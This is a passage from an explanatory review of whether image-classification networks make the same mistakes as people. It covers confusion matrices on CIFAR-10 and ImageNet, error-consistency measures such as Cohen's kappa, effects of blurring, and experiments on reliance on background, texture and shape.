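| Human answers for each photograph | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The class averages are the rows of the human confusion matrix. They show how often people call deer horses, but not which deer photographs people mislabel. For these three networks, the averages account for roughly 60% to 75% of the improvement that human answers brought over single correct labels. The rest came from people's answers to each individual photograph. Some of the benefit of class averages may come from making the networks less confident, since mixup did slightly better than class averages on DenseNet.

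Labels for each photograph helped the networks less in predicting the correct label than in predicting people's choices. Peterson and colleagues also scored the networks against the correct labels on new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10. On these, labels for each photograph did only slightly better than class averages with VGG (0.49 against 0.51, where lower is better) and DenseNet (0.40 against 0.42), and did worse with PyramidNet (0.35 against 0.32).

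More accurate networks weren't reliably more like people either. Before the further training, the most accurate of the eight networks was not among the three closest to human answers. The average of all eight networks' predictions was closer than any single network's, with a cross-entropy of 0.41, but individual human labels were closer still.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that collecting more human answers can also correct wrong or doubtful labels. A network may then improve because its training labels are more accurate, not because they are soft. In Ho-Phuoc's data, at least four of the six students rejected the official label on 214 photographs. That is only about 2% of the test, but the gains in accuracy were small too. Class averages don't rule this out, because they keep "deer" as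 the leading label for every picture officially labelled as a deer.

To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people label images of digits, about six people per image. They trained some networks on the soft labels and others on single labels decided by a majority vote of the same people. Both sets of labels corrected the same mistakes. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, one network scored 69.8% with the majority labels and 73.7% or 74.7% with soft labels, depending on how much weight "unsure" answers got. Softness did help accuracy, but Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that its main benefits were probabilities closer to people's on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs.

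They also tested soft labels made by a network, using artificial digits designed to be ambiguous. People's most common answer differed from the network's on about a third of these images. Networks trained on these labels easily learned to reproduce them, but their uncertainty didn't match people's. Digits have no fur or habitats, so the size of these effects may not carry over to animals. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to substitute one network's uncertainty for human judgement when testing another.

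### A thousand classes, and ten breeds of dog

CIFAR-10 has only six animals. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) compared people and networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of its 1,000 classes. People can't keep 1,000 labels in mind, so they first made a short list for each photograph. They took the five most probable labels from each of ten networks, added the official label, and asked people which ones fitted. When more than one label seemed plausible, they asked other people to choose the label for the main object from the most promising candidates.

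They then sorted the classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothes. As networks became more accurate, their confusions between groups looked more like people's. This resembles the trend that Ho-Phuoc saw, but much of it may have little to do with objects looking alike. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two classes, and the groups that people and networks confused were often those that appeared together in photographs. In 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects, most people chose a main object other than the official one. The matrix counts each of these as a human error, even though nobody mistook one object for another.

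The short lists also make agreement more likely because, apart from the official label, people could choose only labels that at least one network had ranked in its top five. The experiment therefore couldn't detect cases where people would have mistaken an animal for something outside every network's top five.

Within the broad groups, people confused classes more than networks did, especially dog breeds. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people can't name them. Someone who calls one terrier by another's name may still see the difference between them, so for fine distinctions like these, errors by untrained people are a poor guide to which animals look alike to them.

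Progress was clearer when people judged afterwards whether the networks' mistakes were reasonable. Tsipras and colleagues showed people pictures with proposed labels and found that more accurate networks made fewer mistakes that people rejected. People considered many of the apparent errors to be valid labels.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, had already tried to address the problem of unfamiliar breeds. They chose ten, including the border collie, the dalmatian and the miniature poodle, and let people look at 25 examples of each throughout the test. They recruited 15 people and dropped one who got only 8% right in a warm-up with clean pictures. The warm-up average was about 93%, which left few errors to study, so the main test used blurred and noisy pictures. Each picture appeared first in its worst version and then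 in clearer ones until the person got it right.

Dodge and Karam removed the correct answers from the confusion matrices and correlated the remaining errors. They found no significant correlation between people's errors and those of any of three networks, even after training the networks further on distorted pictures. This is a more direct test than comparing coloured grids, and the result is the opposite.

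But a moderate correlation would have been hard to detect in this experiment. Ten breeds give 90 possible confusions, and there were only 100 test photographs for each type of distortion. Since a network gives one answer per picture, it would average only about one error per possible confusion at any level of distortion, even if it got every picture wrong. When the distortion was mild, people made so few errors that Dodge and Karam call the correlations unreliable. When it was severe, networks without the further training labelled most pictures as one or two breeds. This extreme response bias hides whatever the networks had learned about which dogs look alike. The further training reduced the bias, but there were still too few pictures.

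### What a high correlation can hide

The strongest agreement comes from Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*. They trained a network without labels, using contrastive learning. In this method, each photograph is copied and the copies are altered, for example by cropping or recolouring. The network learns to represent copies of the same photograph similarly and copies of different photographs differently. They trained it on photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion collection that shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

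Kataoka and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging the representations of ten examples from each class and assigning every other photograph to the class with the nearest average. They compared the confusion matrix with the human one from CIFAR-10H using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9 at every layer of the network. A network trained with labels scored lower in its early layers and about the same in its deep ones.

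So a network trained without class labels can make roughly the same confusions as people. But a correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence about animals than it seems.

CIFAR-10 has six animals and four vehicles. Suppose two confusion matrices agree only that correct answers are the most common, and that mistakes within the animals or within the vehicles are more common than mistakes between the two groups. If everything else were random, including which animals get confused with each other, their rank correlation would still average about 0.81, or 0.75 without the correct answers. Most of a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 could therefore come from separating animals from vehicles, which even Higham and Higham's small network did fairly well. A better test for deer would use only the 30 possible confusions among the six animals.

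A few pairs of animals could dominate the comparison between tables. Higham and Higham's network mistook one animal for another 1,237 times, and 289 of those errors (23%) were between cats and dogs, which account for only two of the 30 cells. The ordinary correlation that Dodge and Karam used gives extra weight to cells far from the average, so cats and dogs would count even more heavily. People also confuse cats with dogs, so a network could score well on this measure even if its mistakes about deer were nothing like people's. Rank correlation limits the effect of large counts, but it gives small differences between rare confusions as much weight as real differences.

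A correlation between class tables can't show whether people and networks mislabel the same photographs. Wei and colleagues used a network's representations to divide the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar pictures. People's wrong labels differed between clusters of the same class, such as deer, and the average for the whole class hides this.

Wei and colleagues also made artificial labels that copied the overall human confusion rates but did not depend on how each individual picture looked. If people had labelled a certain share of deer as horses, the same share of deer, chosen at random, got that label. They then trained the same kind of network on the human labels and on the artificial ones. It reached 77.7% accuracy with the most error-filled set of human labels and 86.7% with artificial labels made to match. The two sets had essentially the same confusion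 matrix, but people's mistakes fell on misleading pictures, which made those mistakes harder for the network to overcome. Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) had found a similar gap when they compared people and networks directly. The networks matched people's pattern of errors for whole classes of objects, but not for individual images.

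## Image-by-image comparisons in controlled recognition tests

To find out whether networks and people fail on the same pictures, researchers need many answers to each picture, and pictures hard enough for everyone to make mistakes. Vision laboratories usually cause mistakes by showing pictures for a fraction of a second, degrading them, or both.

### Two objects and a tenth of a second

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, monkeys and networks on 2,400 pictures of 24 objects. Eight of the objects were animals: bear, bird, camel, dog, elephant, rhino, spider and zebra. For each picture, a computer drew a three-dimensional model of the object at a random angle, size and position, and pasted it onto an unrelated photograph, so a camel could appear indoors as easily as outdoors. Shared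 backgrounds, which might lead a network to confuse deer with frogs, therefore couldn't explain any confusions here.

Each trial showed a picture for a tenth of a second, followed by two objects to choose from. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs. Online, 1,472 people made 927,296 choices. Five macaques made another 836,117 on touchscreens in their cages, for drops of juice. The researchers also tested six networks of different designs, all already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only the final step of each network to give probabilities for these 24 objects, then compared its probabilities for the two choices on each trial.

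To keep response bias out of the comparison, they scored every observer with a sensitivity index called d′:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

For dogs against camels, the hit rate is the share of dog pictures for which the observer chose "dog", and the false-alarm rate is the share of camel pictures for which the observer chose "dog". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An observer who chooses "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of camels has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. An observer who chooses "dog" more readily, for 95% of dogs and 32% of camels, has almost the same d′.

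Rajalingham and colleagues calculated these scores at four levels of detail, from whole objects down to single images paired with single alternatives. At each level they correlated an observer's scores with those of the 1,472 people pooled together, and corrected the result for noise:

consistency = r(observer, people) / √(r(observer, observer) × r(people, people))

The two correlations under the square root measure how consistent each set of scores is between two halves of the trials. A classifier that behaved exactly like the pooled people would score 1 on average, even with noisy data.

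| What the scores describe | Number of scores | Five other people | Five macaques | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard each object is | 24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| How easily each pair gets confused | 276 | 0.94 | 0.77 | about 0.8 |
| How hard each image is | 240 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| How hard each image is against each alternative | 5,520 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The two lower rows are based on ten pictures of each object, and people judged each picture about 1,400 times. These rows also leave out the average for each object, so a network's score doesn't improve just because zebras are generally easy for it to recognize.

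In the upper rows, the network matches people about as well as monkeys do. For example, people, monkeys and networks all tended to confuse camels with dogs. In the lower rows, the network matches people clearly less well than monkeys do, and the camel images it confused with dogs were often not the ones people did. The square of a consistency is the share of repeatable variation accounted for, so the network accounted for about 38% of the repeatable variation in how hard people found different images of the same object, and the monkeys for about 59%.

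### Looking for an explanation

Rajalingham and colleagues tested whether an object's size, distance from the centre of the picture, angle, and contrast with the background could explain the remaining image-by-image difference between networks and people. Together, these four properties explained only about 10% of it. On average, they affected the network and people in similar ways, and both did better with large, central objects seen from a familiar angle.

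The team then tried to make the best network, Inception-v3, agree more closely with people. They gave it pictures that were sharp in the middle and coarse at the edges, as on the human retina. They changed the method for the final step and gave that step more examples. They also trained the whole network further on 6.9 million computer-made pictures of 1,049 other objects. None of these changes significantly improved agreement, and training the network only on the computer-made pictures reduced it. Averaging several copies with different random starting points didn't close the gap on individual images either.

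The networks also differed from people in similar ways. Two versions of Inception-v3 trained from different random starts shared 79% of their repeatable differences from people. Networks with other designs shared 70% of theirs with Inception-v3, while versions of Inception-v3 trained partly on the computer-made pictures shared 57%. So in this experiment, changing the training pictures altered the errors more than changing the design did, though neither change made the errors more like people's.

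These figures compare each observer with an average of more than a thousand people. No single person matches that average exactly, so a network might match it poorly and still resemble some individual. Rajalingham and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they would have needed many answers from each person to each picture, and their 1,472 participants each judged any given picture only once or twice on average.

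### Comparing observers in pairs

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compare observers one pair at a time, using a measure called error consistency that keeps the pictures separate. They object that most earlier methods pool answers over many trials and lose information about single pictures. Those methods include the confusion difference matrices that Geirhos used in 2017, which subtract people's confusion table from a network's.

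Suppose two observers each label 100 deer photographs and each get 80 right, with their results lining up like this:

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 68 | 12 |
| First observer wrong | 12 | 8 |

The observers match on 76 photographs, the 68 that both got right and the 8 that both got wrong. As before, luck alone would make two observers with 80% accuracy match on 68% of the photographs, so Cohen's kappa is:

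kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Two observers can match on 76% of the photographs and have a kappa of only 0.25 because most of the matches come from both being good at the task. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret kappa. Suppose the second observer copies the first observer's result on some of the photographs and is independent on the rest. If both are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Copying a quarter of the results gives a match rate of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, where 0.68 is the match rate expected if the observers were fully independent.

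Kappa ignores which wrong label each observer gave, so it can show that a network and people tend to misclassify the same deer images, but not that they mistake the deer for the same animal.

### Networks agree with networks

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to data from earlier experiments, in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 classes. The classes included cats, dogs, birds and bears, but no deer, frogs or horses. Ten people had judged three kinds of altered picture: black silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. These are the average kappas for the shape-and-texture pictures, on which observers scored a point for naming the shape:

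| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a later standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has a brain-inspired design, with loops that let it process a picture repeatedly. Its developers had presented it as the best available model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Yet its errors were no closer to people's than an ordinary network's were, and its kappa with that network was close to the highest recorded for any pair. The highest, 0.793, was between two networks with very different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

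More accurate networks did not reliably agree more with people. Among 16 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people on silhouettes, about the same on line drawings and shape-and-texture pictures, and slightly less on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks use much the same strategy as one another, and that it is very different from the one people use.

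### How unequal accuracy holds kappa down

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the networks did far worse than the people. On the shape-and-texture pictures, people averaged 77.5% and ResNet-50 got 18%. If one observer is right on 77.5% of pictures and the other on 18%, then on at least 59.5% of them one is right and the other wrong, so kappa can't be high however similar their errors are.

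Geirhos and colleagues give the limit on how often two observers can match. Putting it into the formula for kappa, with *p* as the higher accuracy and *q* as the lower, gives the highest possible value:

highest kappa = 2*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

For ResNet-50 and an average person, the maximum possible kappa is about 0.12. The actual figure of 0.068 is more than half of that, though far below the 0.331 for two people. For line drawings, the maximum is only about 0.05 because people got 87% of them right and ResNet-50 got 14%, so a result close to zero was guaranteed. For silhouettes, it is about 0.55, since ResNet-50 got 54% right and people about 75%. This higher limit may partly explain why agreement improved with better networks on silhouettes but not on the other two.

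The networks are still not humanlike, since they recognised 14% of a set of line drawings and people recognised 87%. That large gap is in the number of pictures they fail to recognise, and kappa adds little information about which pictures those are.

The comparison between pairs of networks and pairs of people is safer, because accuracies within each group were mostly similar. But lapses of attention, which networks don't have, may have lowered the agreement between people.

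When the networks differ a lot in accuracy, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of a network's results that are copied from people, whatever the network's accuracy.

### Larger training sets and uncertain rankings

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) made a much bigger comparison, testing 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches and pictures with noise or inverted colours. Usually four to six people judged each kind. Networks trained on picture collections much larger than ImageNet tended to agree better with people. The network that agreed best was trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with text. People still agreed more with one another than with any network.

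The benchmark calculates kappa separately for each person and each strength of each alteration, then averages the results. Many of those kappas rest on only 160 pictures, and the original work gave no margins of error. Klein and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing trials at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score thousands of times. The spread of those scores shows how much the result might have changed with slightly different data.

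The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was much less certain. Each network's margin of error overlapped with those of its neighbours in the list. The order as a whole was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 between the original order and the recalculated ones. The benchmark can therefore separate a network near the top from one near the bottom, but not the fifth from the sixth. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, which uses these data in a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain. A CLIP network again came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

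In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 trials, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole difference between people and networks in the 2021 data. They suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%. Above 90%, errors are so rare that a few pictures can change the result substantially.

### Blurring the network's pictures

By 2026, the network closest to people on this benchmark was Imagen, a picture-generating program that researchers had turned into a classifier, with a reported kappa of 0.31. Some took this as a sign that learning to generate pictures leads to more humanlike vision. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail.

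In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shrinking was enough. They gave shrunken or blurred pictures to a large network trained by the CLIP method, leaving the network unchanged. The people had seen the pictures without this extra blurring.

| Observer | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP network, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
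| CLIP network, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP network, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.06 without any retraining. It helped almost every network tested, though too much blurring made agreement worse. Imagen's score therefore doesn't need to be explained by its ability to generate pictures.

Wolff and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by trying several on the benchmark, which could have inflated the result. But they also had an independent reason to expect blurring to help, because people are more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. When they filtered the pictures according to published measurements of this sensitivity, kappa was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. On the original pictures, the network had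 apparently been using detail that people couldn't take in so quickly.

The blurred network also had the same accuracy as people, 72%, which makes a high kappa easier to reach, but this probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. With accuracies of 78% and 72%, the highest possible kappa is still about 0.84, far above the network's original 0.28. But this calculation uses overall averages, and the difference in accuracy may have been larger for some kinds of picture.

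As accuracy approaches 100%, however, the limit becomes severe, and a network's kappa with people can fall simply because it makes fewer mistakes. If one observer never errs and another is right 94% of the time, they match on 94% of the pictures. Chance would also produce 94%, so kappa is 0. The best CIFAR-10 networks are close to this point. A network with 99.6% accuracy can't have a kappa above about 0.12 with a person who gets 94% right, even if the person also misses every picture that the network misses.

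Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest average kappa any set of answers could achieve with the people in the benchmark was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than the 0.43 between people because answers that follow the majority can agree with each person better than people agree with each other. Networks therefore have plenty of room to increase their agreement with people, unless they are nearly always right.

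### Agreeing on the wrong label

Misclassification agreement, which Xu, Bikakis and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the wrong labels that two observers give to the same images. Suppose two observers both misclassify the same 40 images of deer, and each labels 20 of them as horses and 20 as frogs. By chance, they would agree on about 20 images. If they agree on 30, the measure is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

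Xu, Bikakis and colleagues applied both measures to 14 kinds of altered picture from the 2021 benchmark. Pairs of networks included the most similar pairs, pairs of people were in between, and pairs of one person and one network were the least similar. But the two measures often gave different results. On heavily degraded pictures, two observers could get mostly the same pictures wrong yet hardly agree on how to label them. People may have been guessing at some of these pictures, which contained almost nothing recognisable.

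To deal with this, Xu, Dickens and colleagues built a scale of difficulty in 2026 from people's own performance. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common unit, but we can compare how much each one hurts recognition. Their scale first turns accuracy *a* into log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out the values near 100%. It then measures how far a condition falls from normal:

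difficulty score = (mean log-odds on altered pictures − mean log-odds on unaltered pictures) / standard deviation on unaltered pictures

On unaltered pictures, the mean was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. An alteration that lowered people's accuracy to 60%, or 0.41, would score about (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or −6.2. The scores fell into four groups: normal pictures, moderately altered pictures, severely altered pictures, and pictures on which people did no better than chance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues left out the last group when ranking networks, because errors on those pictures reveal little.

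The researchers compared 31 networks of three types. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, as Higham and Higham's does. Vision transformers mostly divide the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Vision-language networks learn from pictures together with text, and those tested were versions of CLIP and a similar system, BLIP. For each network, the researchers averaged the two kinds of agreement with people and divided that average by the agreement between people.

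The vision-language networks were the most consistently close to people. On moderately altered pictures, convolutional networks were about as close, and both were closer than the transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate on normal pictures. On severely altered pictures, the transformers caught up with the vision-language networks and the convolutional networks fell behind. A single ranking over all the pictures would have hidden this reversal.

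No network agreed with people overall nearly as much as people agreed with each other. But when Xu, Dickens and colleagues compared only the wrong labels given to moderately altered pictures, several networks matched people nearly as well as people matched each other. They suggest that a mild alteration can hide the right answer while making a particular wrong one seem likely, and that some of these false leads mislead both people and networks. If so, a network that fails on different pictures from people may still give the same wrong answer as people when both fail on the same picture. Severe alterations produced fewer false leads, and people's wrong answers varied more from person to person. At very low contrast, for example, people agreed well about which pictures were too faint to recognise but gave them different wrong labels.

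We can't tell from this whether the vision-language networks did better because they learned from text. They also differ from many of the others in the number and variety of pictures they were trained on, and the 2021 comparison had already linked larger training sets to better agreement. CLIP and BLIP date from 2021 and 2022, so the results may not apply to newer multimodal models, which can discuss a picture as well as label it.

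### Is a brief look at a distorted picture a fair test?

People don't normally identify objects from a fifth-of-a-second glimpse of a scrambled photograph. Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial pictures by pointing to neuroscience, where simple bars of light, which are also unnatural, helped researchers discover what cells in the visual system respond to. Rajalingham and colleagues argue more directly that a complete model of human vision would have to match people on every picture, so a model that fails to do so on even one set of pictures can be rejected.

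That argument works for modeling human vision, but it is less helpful for judging whether a classifier makes strange mistakes on ordinary photographs. A network could differ from people on line drawings, which ImageNet training hardly prepares it for, and still make understandable mistakes about deer in fields. Rajalingham's random backgrounds have a similar drawback. They rule out background as a cause of the confusions, but a network that labels deer by their surroundings might make its oddest mistakes on the kind of photograph the experiment leaves out.

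A separate problem is that people see each picture only briefly, while the network receives the whole picture at full sharpness with no time limit. In the 2021 benchmark, a burst of visual noise also followed each picture to stop people from processing it further. Wolff and colleagues' results suggest that a good part of the gap came from this difference in viewing conditions. Blurring the pictures removed more than half of the gap for the CLIP network.

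## Altered pictures that show what a network relies on

Higham and Higham's network mislabeled deer as frogs and as cats slightly more often than as horses. The confusion counts don't show why, because photographs of deer and frogs may have several features in common. Researchers can test each shared feature by changing only that feature in a picture and seeing whether the label changes.

A network might confuse deer with frogs for at least four reasons. Deer and frogs may appear against similar backgrounds, in similar browns and greens. The network may respond more to surface texture than to body shape. At 32 by 32 pixels, the outline may be too coarse to help distinguish them. Or the photographs may contain faint patterns that affect the network but that people don't notice. Most of the experiments with altered pictures used larger photographs than CIFAR-10's, and few included deer or frogs,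 so applying their results to CIFAR-10's deer is mostly inference.

### Backgrounds

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal sets it off, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures from ten camera traps in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those ten places and 41% of pictures from nine places that were not in its training data, although the animals were much the same.

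When the team cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at the familiar places and 20% at the new ones. The second rate is still more than twice the first, so the background can't be the only reason for the gap, though a rectangular crop leaves some of it in. Lighting and cameras also varied from place to place. The error rates cover all the species together, so they don't show which animals the network confused. Researchers still use these pictures to study changes of location, as in *WildIng* (2026).

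In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues changed the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into nine broad groups, including dogs, birds, reptiles and fish, but not deer. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still chose the right group about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

The team then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting and pasting can confuse a network by itself, so they compared backgrounds from the same group with backgrounds from random groups. These are the results for ResNet-50:

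| Training pictures | Accuracy, background from same group | Accuracy, background from random group |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine groups | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Without the helpful background, the first network scored 6 points lower and the second 14 points lower. Higham and Higham's network learned only ten broad classes, which makes it more like the second. But Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that the number of classes or training pictures explained the difference. They did find that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, and Higham and Higham's network was not very accurate. Grass and leaves may plausibly have affected how it labelled deer, but nobody tested this by pasting the deer onto other backgrounds.

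### Colour and scrambled pixels

In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whose classes include deer, frogs and cats. It was 88.9% accurate on the normal photographs. The same design was 57.3% accurate when trained and tested on photographs with their pixels scrambled. Scrambling destroys edges and textures, which depend on neighbouring pixels, but keeps every colour.

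This result doesn't show what colour can do alone, because Ivan moved the pixels in the same way in every picture. If many deer photographs had a brown middle and green edges, the brown pixels would always land in one set of places and the green ones in another, and a network could learn that layout. A simpler network, in which every unit receives input from every pixel, scored 59.3% with or without scrambling.

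For each class, Ivan correlated the network's confusion tables from before and after scrambling. The average correlation was 0.87, but the calculation seems to include correct answers, which would raise the average. Deer had the lowest correlation, 0.645, followed by bird and frog at about 0.75. The network's answers about deer therefore changed more than its answers about any other class when edges and textures disappeared. Colour and layout seem to explain its deer confusions less well than its confusions between cats and dogs, which remained the most common error. This is weak evidence, because a drop in correct deer answers could also have lowered the correlation.

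Colour also mattered little when the photographs were intact. Networks given only one colour channel (red, green or blue) were about 2 percentage points less accurate than a network given all three. A CIFAR-10 network apparently doesn't need most of the colour information if it has edges and textures, though it may still use colour when it is available.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, altered the network instead of the pictures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and removed the weights that a network needed only for one class. Without its airplane weights, a network labelled airplanes as birds and ships, and the researchers pointed out that all three often have a blue background. A small network and a much deeper one showed similar patterns, so the cause probably lies in the photographs rather than the network's design. But the researchers didn't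 change any backgrounds, so the blue background is a reasonable guess at the cause, not a tested one.

### Texture against shape

In most photographs, an animal's shape and texture point to the same label. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which they point to different labels. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. One picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant. The kappa comparison used these same pictures, so the 16 classes again leave out deer, frogs and horses.

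People saw each picture briefly and clicked on the class they saw. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

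The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet without learning whole shapes. One that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, still had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the repainted ones, the figure was only 10%.

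In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the mixed pictures because the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so the texture clue appears in many more places than the shape clue. The human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the 16 classes, which may have steered them towards shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the pictures are hard to make out. When 88 people named the shapes or the textures, agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 would be perfect. The paper also objects to reporting only the shares of shape and texture among the answers that match either one, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80%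 and 20%. When networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they still named the texture more often (21% of the pictures) than the shape (4%), but most of their answers matched neither.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, rather than making shape and texture compete, and measured how much accuracy was left. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away most of the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a paw, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

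They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the contours of small parts. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy in the 6 by 6 test, so the weakness isn't built into the design. Shuffling also adds straight seams that no real animal has, which may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

The two experiments test different things, since a network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still recognise most ordinary photographs without texture. In both experiments, though, the older networks did not need an object's overall shape, which people seem to use most.

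### Animals without their surfaces

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, scored animals separately from manufactured objects. They filled silhouettes with the texture of something else, such as a camel with a zebra's stripes, and also tested plain black silhouettes and outline drawings. Each set had 20 animals and 20 manufactured objects. The table shows how many of each passed the test with VGG-19, the better of their two networks:

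| Test | Animals | Manufactured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed texture: shape's label more probable than texture's | 3 | 14 |
| Borrowed texture: shape's label in the top five | 1 | 7 |
| Black silhouette: right label in the top five | 7 | 13 |
| Outline drawing: right label in the top five | 0 | 2 |

People had no trouble with any of these pictures. Some of the networks' mistakes were nothing like human ones. VGG-19 labelled a porcupine's silhouette a bald eagle, and AlexNet labelled a lion's silhouette a goose. Colour mattered even in silhouettes, where it is unrelated to the object. VGG-19 got half of the 40 silhouettes right when they were black, but only nine when they were red.

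Baker and colleagues suspected that the network recognised pieces of an outline but ignored how they fitted together. To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts. For five of the six, the network's top five labels still included the right one. People who saw the rearranged shapes for one second named only 23% of them. The team then put the parts back and gave the outlines sawtooth edges. People named 92%, but the network got none right. Six silhouettes are very few, and the camel was the only animal among them, but people and the network differed sharply on both tests.

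The network did worse with animals, perhaps because small pieces of one animal's outline look much like pieces of another's. A hammer's claw and a trombone's long thin tubes, by contrast, are distinctive even on their own. Baker and colleagues suggest that animals differ more in their proportions, such as the length of the neck compared with the body, and that the network doesn't use these.

This could explain why deer aren't mistaken for horses more often. People expect a classifier to confuse the two because they have a similar build, with a long neck and a deep body on four long legs. A network that doesn't use the overall build is less likely to make that mistake, and its errors would depend more on texture, colour and background. It could then label deer as frogs or cats about as often as horses, which would match the counts fairly well. But this explanation is inferred from other animals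 and other networks, and a network could still confuse deer with horses because their legs share some local contours.

### Thirty-two pixels across

These results are also difficult to apply to CIFAR-10 because its photographs are so small that individual hairs disappear, and "texture" can mean little more than a patch of uneven brown. A filter five pixels wide covers about a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only about 2% of the width of the 224-pixel pictures that Burgert and colleagues used. A single filter can cover a deer's whole head in a CIFAR-10 picture, so local and overall shape are harder to tell apart.

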